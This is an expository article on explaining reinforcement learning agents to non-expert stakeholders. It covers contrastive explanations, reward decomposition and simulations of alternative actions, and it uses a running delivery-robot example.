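# Contrastive and model-based explanations of reinforcement learning agents for non-expert stakeholders

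## What a reinforcement learning agent is asked to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it for games, robots, driving and planning medical treatment. These programs often perform well but are hard to understand, and a research field called explainable reinforcement learning aims to make them easier to understand. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from the field and found no agreement among researchers on how to classify them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most of the methods serve developers and experts. Stakeholders, meaning people who use, supervise or are affected by such a program and need not know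 how it works inside, usually want to know "why this action and not that one?" or "why can't you do what I propose?"

### States, rewards and Q-values

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The situation, as the agent receives it, is called the state. The reward is a single number, and designers try to set it so that collecting a lot of it means doing the job. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a robot that receives a reward of 1 for every empty can it collects and a reward of -3 whenever its battery goes flat and someone has to rescue it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

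Actions can pay off, or do damage, long after the agent takes them. So the agent needs a measure of the long run, and the usual one is the Q-value: the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an action *a* in a state *s*, under a policy π, the formula is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}R_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;S_t=s,\;A_t=a\right]$$

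Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action taken at time *t*, $R_{t+2}$ is the next reward, and so on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all the chance outcomes possible while the agent follows π. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it comes, which works for a task that ends, such as one delivery. Many agents take the action with the highest Q-value. Outside toy problems, these values are estimates, often from a neural network.

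### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building. It receives a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for each move. If it slips, it loses 8 but still delivers the parcel. Rewards are not discounted. The robot can take three routes from its current position to the destination.

| Route | Moves | What can happen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 7 | Nothing goes wrong | 10 − 7 = 3 |
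| Corridor | 4 | One move crosses a wet stretch, with a 50% chance of a slip | 10 − 4 − (0.5 × 8) = 2 |
| Service door | 2 | The door opens only with a card, and the robot has none | None: the robot cannot go this way |

The robot takes the long route because 3 is more than 2. A porter who sees it turn away from the short corridor asks why.

### Why "3 is more than 2" does not help

As an account of how the robot chose, "3 is more than 2" is correct and complete. It is also useless to the porter.

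One difficulty is that the robot is avoiding something that has not happened. When it turns away from the corridor, nobody has slipped. The 2 is an average, and no single trip yields it: a corridor trip brings 6 without a slip and −2 with one. Half of all corridor trips would therefore have beaten the long way. A porter who once watched another robot cross safely has real evidence for the corridor, even though the long way is better on average.

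Gajcin and Dusparic compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples to, say, sort loan applications. That system's decision depends on the current application and the system's parameters. A reinforcement learning agent's choice can also depend on events long before it or goals far ahead. In their example, an agent moves around a grid with coloured keys, matching locks and patches of dangerous ice. If the agent moves right, it may be because it picked up the blue key some time ago, because the blue lock lies far ahead, or because it prioritises speed over avoiding the ice. A method that only highlights the important parts of the present scene can miss all of these reasons.

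The Q-value also combines an action's costs and benefits into one number. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) observed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* that a person can compare two Q-values to see how strongly the agent prefers one action, but cannot see the costs and benefits behind the preference. For example, a completely dry corridor of eight moves would have the same value as the wet corridor, 2, although mopping the floor would help only in the wet one and the porter can do nothing about the length of the other.

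Another problem is that the porter thinks in terms of wet floors, doors and cards, while the agent's state can be any set of readings that proved useful in training. In the simple strategy game that Anderson and colleagues built for their experiment, the agent received the state as seven greyscale images of 40 by 40 pixels, or 11,200 numbers. Each image held one kind of information, such as health, enemy tanks or small forts, so the numbers had meaning, but a player would not describe the scene by listing them. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this problem vocabulary mismatch.

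### Fact, foil and what separates them

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller's leading conclusion was that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. The psychologist Denis Hilton, quoted in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), likewise said that every why-question has an implicit "rather than". Miller brought into AI the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact", for the event that happened, and "foil", for the one that did not. For an agent, the fact is what it did, and the foil is the alternative the user had in mind.

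Whether an explanation answers a "why" question depends on the foil, which is the alternative the asker has in mind. Miller gives the example of answering "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" with "Because she was hot". This is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

Lipton's 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause, and adds a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P for which the history of not-Q contains no corresponding event. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* applies the rule to the question of why the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite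 him too. Lewis's wish to be among good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

The same applies to the porter's case. The need to deliver the parcel is a cause of the robot's trip, but it doesn't explain why the robot avoided the corridor, since that route also ends in a delivery. The wet stretch does explain the choice, because only the corridor has one. If the foil is the service door instead, the wet stretch is irrelevant and the missing card explains the choice.

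An explanation that gives only what separates fact from foil is called a contrastive explanation. It is attractive in practice because it can be short. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which deals with agents programmed around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, treats a contrastive question as a filter on the full explanation. The answer still explains why the agent did X, but keeps only what is relevant to the difference between X and the foil. Miller adds that an explainer need not know all the causes of the fact, and that a person who names a foil shows which part of the system they do not understand.

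Lipton acknowledged gaps in the rule, and two of them matter a good deal for agents. First, fact and foil usually differ in more than one respect, and some differences may favour the fact while others favour the foil. The long way is dry, but it is also three moves longer. An answer that mentions only the wet floor meets the Difference Condition but leaves out the extra moves. Second, the rule works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients of whom one fell ill. The robot never went down the corridor, so answering the porter requires information about a trip that didn't happen, and the methods in this field differ largely in where they get it.

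Why-questions are usually contrastive, but it is safer not to say they always are. Miller reports that most authors on the subject think all why-questions have a foil, but that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They hold that some questions about plain facts come from curiosity and call for an unbroken causal story, while people tend to ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. Philosophers of science also disagree about whether scientific explanations must be contrastive, and Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, argues that the dispute is mostly about language. These disagreements matter little for the porter's case, because the porter expected the corridor and saw something else, and even Van Bouwel and Weber expect contrastive questions in that situation.

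The harder practical problem is that people often do not state the foil. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a collection of questions that users would put to robots, includes why-questions with no explicit contrast. Drawing on earlier literature, it suggests that the people asking would still expect a contrastive answer. Reading "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?" does not solve this, because, as Miller reports from Lipton, a proper answer would have to list every cause of P. So the system must ask the porter which alternative they meant or guess it, perhaps from what would normally have been done.

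### Contrastive and counterfactual, local and global

A counterfactual explanation states what would have happened, or what the agent would have done, had something been different. It is easy to confuse with a contrastive explanation, partly because some authors call the foil a "counterfactual". Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, follow Miller in distinguishing the two by whether the outcome or its causes are varied. A contrastive question holds the circumstances fixed and introduces another outcome, such as why the robot took the long way rather than the corridor, given the wet floor. A counterfactual explanation changes the circumstances, for example by stating that if the floor had been dry, the corridor would have been worth 6 and the robot would have taken it. In supervised learning, the standard example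 is a rejected loan applicant who learns which details of the application to change to get the loan.

An explanation can be both contrastive and counterfactual. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* gives the example of someone asking why a vehicle took road A. To answer, one supposes that it took another route, finds that the trip would have taken longer, and concludes that it took road A to save time. The answer uses a trip that didn't happen to explain why the vehicle took one road rather than another. Which form the porter needs depends on what they plan to do next, so a porter with a mop will get more from hearing about the dry floor.

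Explanations also differ in how much of the agent's behaviour they cover. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as this morning's choice of route. A global explanation describes the policy across all states, for example that the robot avoids a wet stretch like this one whenever the detour adds fewer than four moves. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions between the agent and its surroundings. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) notes that people may ask contrastive questions about a specific decision or about how a robot decides in general. Narayanan and colleagues worked with global contrastive explanations that compare the agent's whole policy with one the reader already knows, and give the agent's action only where the two policies disagree.

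A local answer can be accurate and still mislead about the policy. The porter who hears "the corridor is wet" may conclude that the robot never crosses wet floors, when it does cross them if the only detour is long enough.

### Foils that fail and foils that cost more

The alternative the porter has in mind may be something the robot cannot do, or something it can do but with a worse result. Sreedharan and colleagues build their method on this distinction and illustrate it with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to reach a key. The agent plans to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20. A user might propose that it simply walk left, through the skull. That action fails, and the explanation is a missing precondition (a condition that must hold for an action to be executable), namely that there must be no skull on the left. Or the user might propose attacking the skull,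 an action the researchers added to the game. The agent can do that, but it costs at least 500. A proposal also counts as failing if every step works but the agent does not reach its goal. The researchers note that if the user's plan is as good as the agent's or better, the system could just adopt it.

The delivery robot can take the corridor, but this foil is worse than the route it chose. It cannot take the other foil, the service door, because it has no card. With a card, the door would be the best route, with a value of 10 − 2 = 8. Telling the porter that the robot rates the long way above the door would therefore be false, and would hide the obvious remedy of giving the robot a card.

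### The competing answers

Researchers have proposed quite different things to tell the porter:

- Some split the expected reward into its parts, so that the porter can see the cost of the extra moves next to the expected cost of a slip.
- Others simulate the trip down the corridor and report what would probably have happened there.
- A third approach uses a causal model to trace how a wet floor leads to a lower reward, or looks for the change in circumstances that would have changed the route.
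- Symbolic methods learn an approximate model of the task in terms the porter already uses, such as "the floor is wet".
- For proposals that cannot work, such as the service door, there are methods that look for the missing precondition or for some other proof that the thing is impossible.
- Model reconciliation starts from the porter's own beliefs and corrects the ones that make the robot's choice look wrong, for instance the belief that the floor is dry.
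- Finally, one can replace the policy with a simplified copy that people can read, or have a language model put the robot's behaviour into ordinary sentences.

These positions differ on whether naming the alternative helps people understand an agent, and on whether an explanation simple enough for the porter is still true of the robot. The results of Narayanan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that naming the alternative helps.

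## Explaining a choice by the rewards the agent expects

The delivery robot chose by comparing only Q-values, the total reward it expected from each action, so anyone who wants the actual reason for its choice rather than a plausible story has good reason to start there. Telling the porter that 3 is more than 2 didn't help. But if the engineers track the expected rewards for the delivery, the moves and the risk of a slip separately, they can explain the choice with the same numbers the robot used.

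Many other methods analyse an agent from outside after training, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that seem to have mattered most. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, warn that such a map may not match what the agent computes, whereas an agent with a split Q-value adds up the parts to choose an action. It also helps that designers often already write the reward as a sum. For example, OpenAI's agent for the strategy game Dota 2 learned from a sum of more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth.

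### One Q-value for each type of reward

In Erwig, Fern and colleagues' *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, programmers label the types of reward in their code, and the labels then serve to explain what the program has learned to do. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, worked out how to do this for reinforcement learning agents in general. At each step the agent receives a list of rewards, one for each type *c*, and it learns a separate Q-value for each type. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

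$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q^{\pi}_{c}(s,a)$$

To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, one subtracts type by type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for the fact, and a negative one is a reason for the foil. For the robot, the calculation looks like this:

| | Delivery | Moves | Slips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 10 | −7 | 0 | 3 |
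| Corridor | 10 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | −3 | +4 | +1 |

The delivery drops out, and Lipton's Difference Condition comes down to subtraction.

### The fewest reasons that suffice

Three differences are easy to read, but a dozen are not. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined the minimal sufficient explanation, which picks out the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages. First add up everything that speaks for the foil:

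$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

The next step is to find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than *d*. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum passes *d* gives this set. For the robot, *d* is 3, the reward lost to the extra moves. The advantage on slips is 4, so "avoiding a slip" is enough by itself.

The definition also has a negative half, which shows why all the chosen advantages were necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the total of the chosen advantages when the smallest advantage is left out. The robot has only one chosen advantage, so leaving it out leaves nothing, and the single disadvantage, "moves", goes into the set. The porter would then hear that the robot went the long way to avoid a slip, even though this meant more moves. The negative half thus fills a gap in Lipton's rule.

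Leaving out unnecessary reasons shortens the explanation more when there are more types of reward. Suppose one route has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 over another, and disadvantages of 6 and 0.5. The advantages of 5 and 3 together outweigh the disadvantages, which total 6.5, so the explanation can omit the 1. It can also omit the 0.5, because the disadvantage of 6 is enough to show that the advantage of 5 would not suffice without the 3. The person therefore reads three reasons instead of five, namely the advantages of 5 and 3 and the disadvantage of 6.

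### The parts must describe the same agent

An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each part separately to maximize its own type of reward, so each part's estimate is based on a different future. Suppose such a robot estimates the value of reaching the junction where the routes divide. The part for moves gives −4, the value if the robot takes the corridor, and the part for slips gives 0, the value if it takes the long way. Adding 10 for the delivery gives a total of 6, although neither route is worth more than 3.

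Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One agent of this kind stood right below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The part for gold included the reward for going back for the gold, which the agent could no longer do once it took the treasure and the game ended. Their method finds the action with the highest total, then updates every part as if the agent will take that action next. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores a value for every state and action in a table. The proof does not extend to neural networks, but in the grid world their version with simple networks came close to the true values.

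Their case studies were for experts. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the split showed that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. An engineer can use that finding to change the reward, but a porter could do little with it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues also offer the technique to designers in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and extend it to a broad class called actor-critic agents.

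### What people learned from the bars

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. Most had played strategy games, however: 78% had at least ten hours' experience. They watched an agent make 14 decisions about what to attack. The researchers split them into four groups:

- The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score.
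- A second group also saw saliency maps.
- A third saw bars for the six types of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one, for each possible action.
- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent works. Each of four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, was worth 25%. Finer points raised the participant's mark slightly, and errors lowered it slightly.

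Only the group with both maps and bars scored significantly better than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored significantly better than those who hadn't, so the bars probably helped. But the study does not show that bars alone are enough to improve scores.

The study does show what kind of thing people can learn from the reward bars. The agent expected heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. The researchers called this paranoia and traced it to training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random to explore. The agent no longer did so after training, but its Q-values still included the damage from those attacks, so the bars accurately showed predictions that were wrong. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

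Participants also had to predict each action before they saw it, and the explanations helped less with this task. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both maps and bars did worst and the control group did best. One participant found it "confusing all around". The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined. At another decision, where the effect on the agent's own health was crucial, everyone who had only the bars guessed wrong.

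Septon and colleagues got a clearer result with an easier question. They showed people several agents with different priorities, in a driving simulation (127 participants after screening) and in the game Pacman (159). For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, they asked which mattered more to the agent. People who saw reward bars did significantly better in both settings, though in the driving study they were no more confident or satisfied than the others. The researchers suspect the bars may have suited the task too well, since they show almost exactly what participants had to work out. In Pacman, the bars covered only the action the agent chose, so the benefit there did not come from comparing that action with a foil.

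Another reason for caution is that Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the hybrid reward architecture, which Juozapaitis and colleagues had found misleading. The bars showed the numbers these agents added up when choosing an action, but those numbers may have been poor forecasts of the rewards the agents later collected.

### Someone has to choose the parts

These explanations depend on someone splitting the reward sensibly before training starts. If the delivery robot's engineers had recorded slips and moves together as "travel", the difference between the routes would have been a single +1 for travel, which would not have helped the porter understand the robot's choice. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which parts they would recognise, but leave this to future work.

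A robot's choices are harder to explain this way, because robots act through small movements. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, point out that "move left" is ambiguous if several objects are to the left of the robot's gripper. They instead explain whole actions, such as picking up a particular object, and give separate rewards for properties like colour and shape. In one example, a robot arm has to pick up cubes, with some colours ranked above others. It picks a blue cube over a red one because the blue cube's advantage on colour outweighs its disadvantage on shape. The system puts these differences into template sentences or passes them to a language model that answers questions about them. This makes the numbers easier to read but adds no information about the choice.

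The bars also don't show which features of the situation matter. The porter can see that slips count against the corridor, for example, but not that the cause is one wet stretch halfway along. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and try to learn which parts of the state account for each type of reward.

The bars also don't show what will happen. A −4 for slips could mean an even chance of a fall scored at −8, or a certain stumble scored at −4. The chart would look the same in both cases, but the difference may matter to a porter deciding whether to fetch a mop. Designers can address this by putting simulated outcomes next to the bars, or by building the agent to predict events as well as rewards.

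### Agents that choose by readable predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, take the second route. The designer picks features that people understand, such as the number of slips. The agent then learns to predict how much of each feature will accumulate if it takes a given action and follows its policy afterwards. The formula is the same as for a Q-value, with the feature in place of the reward. A second part of the agent, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns the list of predictions $\hat{Q}_F$ into a Q-value:

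$$\hat{Q}(s,a)=\hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

For the delivery robot, the predictions would be 1 delivery, 7 moves and 0 slips on the long way, and 1 delivery, 4 moves and 0.5 slips in the corridor. The combining function would multiply deliveries by 10, moves by −1 and slips by −8, then add the results, which gives 3 for the long way and 2 for the corridor, as before. But the porter can now learn that the long way takes three more moves and avoids a 50% chance of a slip.

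Engineers could produce the same explanation by attaching a slip predictor to an ordinary agent, but the difference in slips, even if real, might then have played no part in the choice. Lin and colleagues' agent computes Q-values only from its predictions, so any difference between two actions' Q-values must come from a difference in their predictions.

Usually the combining function is a neural network without fixed weights, so it takes some work to say how much each prediction contributed. The researchers use a technique called integrated gradients. It moves in small steps from the foil's predictions, $x_b$, to those of the preferred action, $x_a$, and averages how strongly the Q-value responds to each feature *i* along the way:

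$$\theta_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\hat{C}\big(x_b+\alpha(x_a-x_b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Multiplying $\theta_i$ by the difference in feature $i$ gives that feature's contribution. The contributions add up to the full difference between the two Q-values, and a minimal sufficient explanation can then shorten the list of contributions. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" when its contributions add up this way. The contributions can add up correctly even if the prediction is wrong, so soundness guarantees less than it may seem to.

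In one of their examples, an agent playing a strategy game built on StarCraft II faced a large attack in the bottom lane. It had the money to defend itself but bought almost nothing and lost. According to the explanation, the agent preferred this because it expected to do a lot of damage in the top lane later. That forecast was far too optimistic, probably because the agent had never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation correctly described why the agent made the choice, and it also exposed the mistaken forecast behind it.

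One drawback of the method is that someone must design features that capture enough of the task for the agent to choose well. Another is that training is circular, because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. Lin and colleagues proved convergence only for agents that store their values in tables, and only under further conditions on the features. In practice the circularity did little harm. Their agents did as well as standard ones in two simple control tasks and as well or better in the strategy game, where the version with 17 features won nearly every game. Lin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, so it is still unclear whether a porter would understand them better than bars.

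### Splitting the reward by time

One can also split the Q-value by when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train an agent to predict each of its next *N* rewards separately, plus one number for everything later. These again add up to the ordinary Q-value. In their example a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount rate of 0.95 the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52, which look alike. Split by time, they are quite different:

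| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down, past the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The drone goes down because it expects to collect the coins sooner that way. For the delivery robot, suppose it crosses the wet stretch on its second move in the corridor. Its expected rewards there would be −1, −5, −1 and 9. From the −5, the porter could tell which move is the problem, but not that the floor is wet, so splitting the rewards by time works best when they are also split by type. Towers and colleagues suggest this combination as future work.

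Their method doesn't require a new agent. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games and reached about the same scores, even when the agents predicted 40 rewards ahead. They expect the method to help researchers and developers, and did not test it on other people.

### Experiential explanations

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train extra models alongside it. These "influence predictors" estimate how strongly each source of reward, such as a goal or a hazard, bears on each state and action. For a source *c* the rule is

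$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Influence depends on the absolute value of the reward, so a hazard and a goal can both have a strong influence. When a user proposes another action, the system simulates both courses, compares the influences along them, and fills in a template. The porter might read that the corridor passes through a region influenced by the wet floor and that the long way "feels safer", although the method does not measure feelings.

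In the first of two studies, 81 people predicted which way an agent would go around obstacles in a grid. Eighty-six percent of those who received experiential explanations got both test questions right, compared with 67% of those who saw average Q-values, 63% of those who saw a heatmap of the agent's values, and 55% of those who received no explanation. The experiential group's advantage was statistically significant only over the group that received no explanation.

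The second study used a game like Minecraft, with 96 participants and scrambled graphics so that nobody could rely on common sense. After an experiential explanation, 72% predicted the agent's next choice correctly, compared with 28% of those who saw the agent's values and 34% of those who saw no explanation. The difference was significant this time, and it is the best evidence so far that non-experts can use reward-based explanations to predict an agent. But the right answer depended on the strongest influence, the kind of thing the explanation listed. Some participants still wanted more, and one wrote that the descriptions explained what the agent was doing, "but not necessarily why".

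Because this method leaves the agent unchanged, its explanations are less closely tied to the agent's choices. When Alabdulkarim and colleagues combined the predictors to guess the agent's actions, the guesses were right 72% of the time in the grid and 73% in the game. In the grid, agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strongest. The formula also brings back the problem with training each part separately, because each predictor's value is calculated as if the next action were the one that leads most directly to its own source of reward, even if that source is a hazard. The predictor for the wet floor therefore measures how easily an agent could get there, and its value could be high at a point on the long way where the robot could still turn back, even though this robot never does.

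## Explaining a choice by simulating the alternative

Reward bars can show the porter that the robot expects to lose 4 points to slips in the corridor, but not what would happen there. A program can instead simulate the trip twice, once down the corridor and once the long way, and report how the two differ in slips, parcels and arrival times. The porter then doesn't have to interpret a reward.

The best argument for this approach is that people seem to work out causes in much the same way. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, argues that they change something in a mental model of the world and simulate what would happen next. In one experiment, participants watched animations in which ball A hit ball B, and B went through a gate or missed it. One group judged whether A had caused the result, and another judged whether the result would have been different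 without A. Across 18 animations, the two sets of judgments had a correlation of 0.96. In other clips, the balls collided in the same way but an obstacle changed where B would have gone without A, and people's causal judgments changed too.

People also simulate the alternative without being told to. Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) found this in *Eye-tracking causality* by recording where participants looked. When participants were asked about causes, about a quarter of their eye movements before the collision landed near the path ball B would have taken alone, compared with 8% when they were asked only where B ended up.

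The porter will therefore probably try to imagine the corridor trip anyway, without knowing how this robot handles wet tiles. A good simulator can model the trip better. However, the evidence that people imagine alternatives concerns colliding balls more than robots choosing routes, and some researchers deny that causal judgments require imagined alternatives.

### Turning the question into a policy

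A simulation has to specify what the robot does at every step, but the porter's question, "Why not the corridor?", specifies the turn at the junction and not what the robot should do when it reaches the wet stretch. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) supplies the missing steps with a foil policy, a complete policy that favours what the user proposed and otherwise follows the agent's preferences.

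In their example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program gives a bonus value, $Q_I$, to the actions the user named, and adds it to the Q-values the agent learned, $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus goes to "right" until the agent is next to a wall, and then to "up". The simulated agent uses $Q_f$ to choose actions in its usual way. For the delivery robot, the long way has a value of 3 and the corridor has a value of 2, so any bonus above 1 makes the simulated robot take the corridor.

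Giving the agent a bonus for following the user's plan is less simple than forcing it to, but the agent can still depart from the plan when doing something else would earn more reward in the long run. The simulation therefore shows how this particular agent would carry out the plan.

The bonus also has to wear off, because the porter asked about this junction and not about every corridor in the building. A weight therefore shrinks it as the simulated state $s_i$ gets further from the state $s_t$ in which the user asked:

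$$w(s_i,s_t)=\exp\left(-d^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance between the two states, and σ sets how far the bonus reaches. The bonus has 37% of its full strength at a distance of σ, less than 2% at 2σ, and almost none at 3σ. The researchers advise simulating at least 3σ steps, by which point the foil policy is the same as the agent's own again.

The program learns $Q_I$ by simulation, paying the agent an extra reward for the named action $a_f$. With γ for the agent's discount rate and $\gamma_f$ for a separate one used for the bonus, the published formula is

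$$R_I(s_i,a_f)=\frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\,w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f)-R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

The action $a_t$ is the one the agent would have chosen, and ε sets how strongly the simulated agent prefers the user's action. If $\gamma_f$ is 0, the simulated agent performs the user's action wherever the bonus still counts. If $\gamma_f$ is close to 1, it may do something else first to get more chances to perform the user's action later.

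The printed formula doesn't match the researchers' description. When the named action earns less than the agent's choice, the bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty, so the order of subtraction should be reversed. The formula also compares only immediate rewards. The delivery robot's first move earns a reward of −1 on either route, so the difference at the junction is 0, even though the corridor is worth less overall. Calculating the bonus from Q-values would avoid both problems.

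### From two simulated trips to one answer

The program now simulates both policies from the current state. It uses a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. If no such model exists, a separate learning program can estimate one. The simulation produces two lists of states and actions, which the porter couldn't read. Learned detectors called concept classifiers translate the states into properties such as "next to a wall". A second function predicts outcomes such as "in a trap", which the designer has marked as good or bad.

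Finally, the program compares the two lists and drops whatever they share. Van der Waa and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One keeps only the consequences unique to the agent's own policy. In the robot example, the porter could then learn that the route takes three extra moves but not why, since the slip happens on the other route. The second keeps the consequences unique to either policy, which gives a better answer: the long way takes three more moves, but the corridor has a wet stretch where the robot may slip.

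Simulating the alternative is harder when outcomes depend on chance. The researchers suggest following the most probable transition at each step or keeping all the branches with their probabilities. The first option can hide the risk that explains the robot's choice. Suppose the chance of a slip were 40% instead of 50%. The corridor would be worth 10 − 4 − (0.4 × 8) = 2.8, so the robot would still take the long way. But the most probable corridor trip has no slip, so the porter would see the robot turn down a short, safe route for no apparent reason. It would be better to report that the robot slips in 40 of 100 simulated trips.

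Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey with 82 people. Participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid, picked the one that better helped them understand the agent, and said which properties of the explanations had influenced their choice. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and ample information to little. The researchers note that the grid was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made single-action explanations seem trivial. The survey also measured preferences rather than understanding, and the researchers left tests on complex tasks for future work.

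### Showing both paths on screen

It is also possible to skip the words and show the user a video. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, do this with a method called COViz. Their agent drives a car on a simulated highway, where it can speed up, slow down, change lanes or do nothing. At every state the program does the following:

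1. It finds the agent's preferred action and its second-best one.
2. It forces the second-best action, then lets the agent continue with its own policy. The whole detour lasts *k* steps, 7 in the studies.
3. It goes back to the saved state and continues with the preferred action.

The video shows the agent's car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that starts in the same place and moves away. The researchers chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but the program could also use an action the user picks. Who should choose the alternative is disputed.

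At the delivery robot's junction, the second-best action is to enter the corridor. Forcing that one move is enough to show the alternative, because once the robot is in the corridor, going on is worth 3 and turning back only 2. The porter would see the robot cross the wet stretch and slip in about half the runs. But if the penalty for a slip were 12 instead of 8, going on would be worth only 1. The simulated robot would then step into the corridor, step back out and take the long way, and the porter would learn very little. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest forcing several actions in a row. The bonus in van der Waa and colleagues' method can have the same effect, because it lasts for more than one step.

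The researchers ran 200 simulations per agent, which produced far too many pairs of paths to show. They therefore ranked the states by importance:

$$Im(s_i)=\left|V(s^{p}_{i+k})-V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

*V* is the total reward the agent expects from a state onwards. The state $s^{p}_{i+k}$ is where the agent ends up after *k* steps if it starts with its preferred action, and $s^{q}_{i+k}$ is where it ends up if it starts with the alternative. The researchers also tried ranking states by the gap between Q-values, but this picked out situations in which the agent quickly returned to its original path, so the two videos looked almost the same.

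The importance score leaves out rewards and costs during the clip, so it doesn't quite estimate what the agent would lose by taking the alternative, which is how Amitai and colleagues describe it. Two moves into the corridor, the delivery robot has already crossed the wet stretch, and its expected remaining reward is 8 points. Two moves into the long way, that figure is 5. The score is 3, but the difference favors the corridor, because any slip would already have happened. The formula is good for finding states where the paths lead to different places, but not for judging which path is better.

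### Videos and reward bars together

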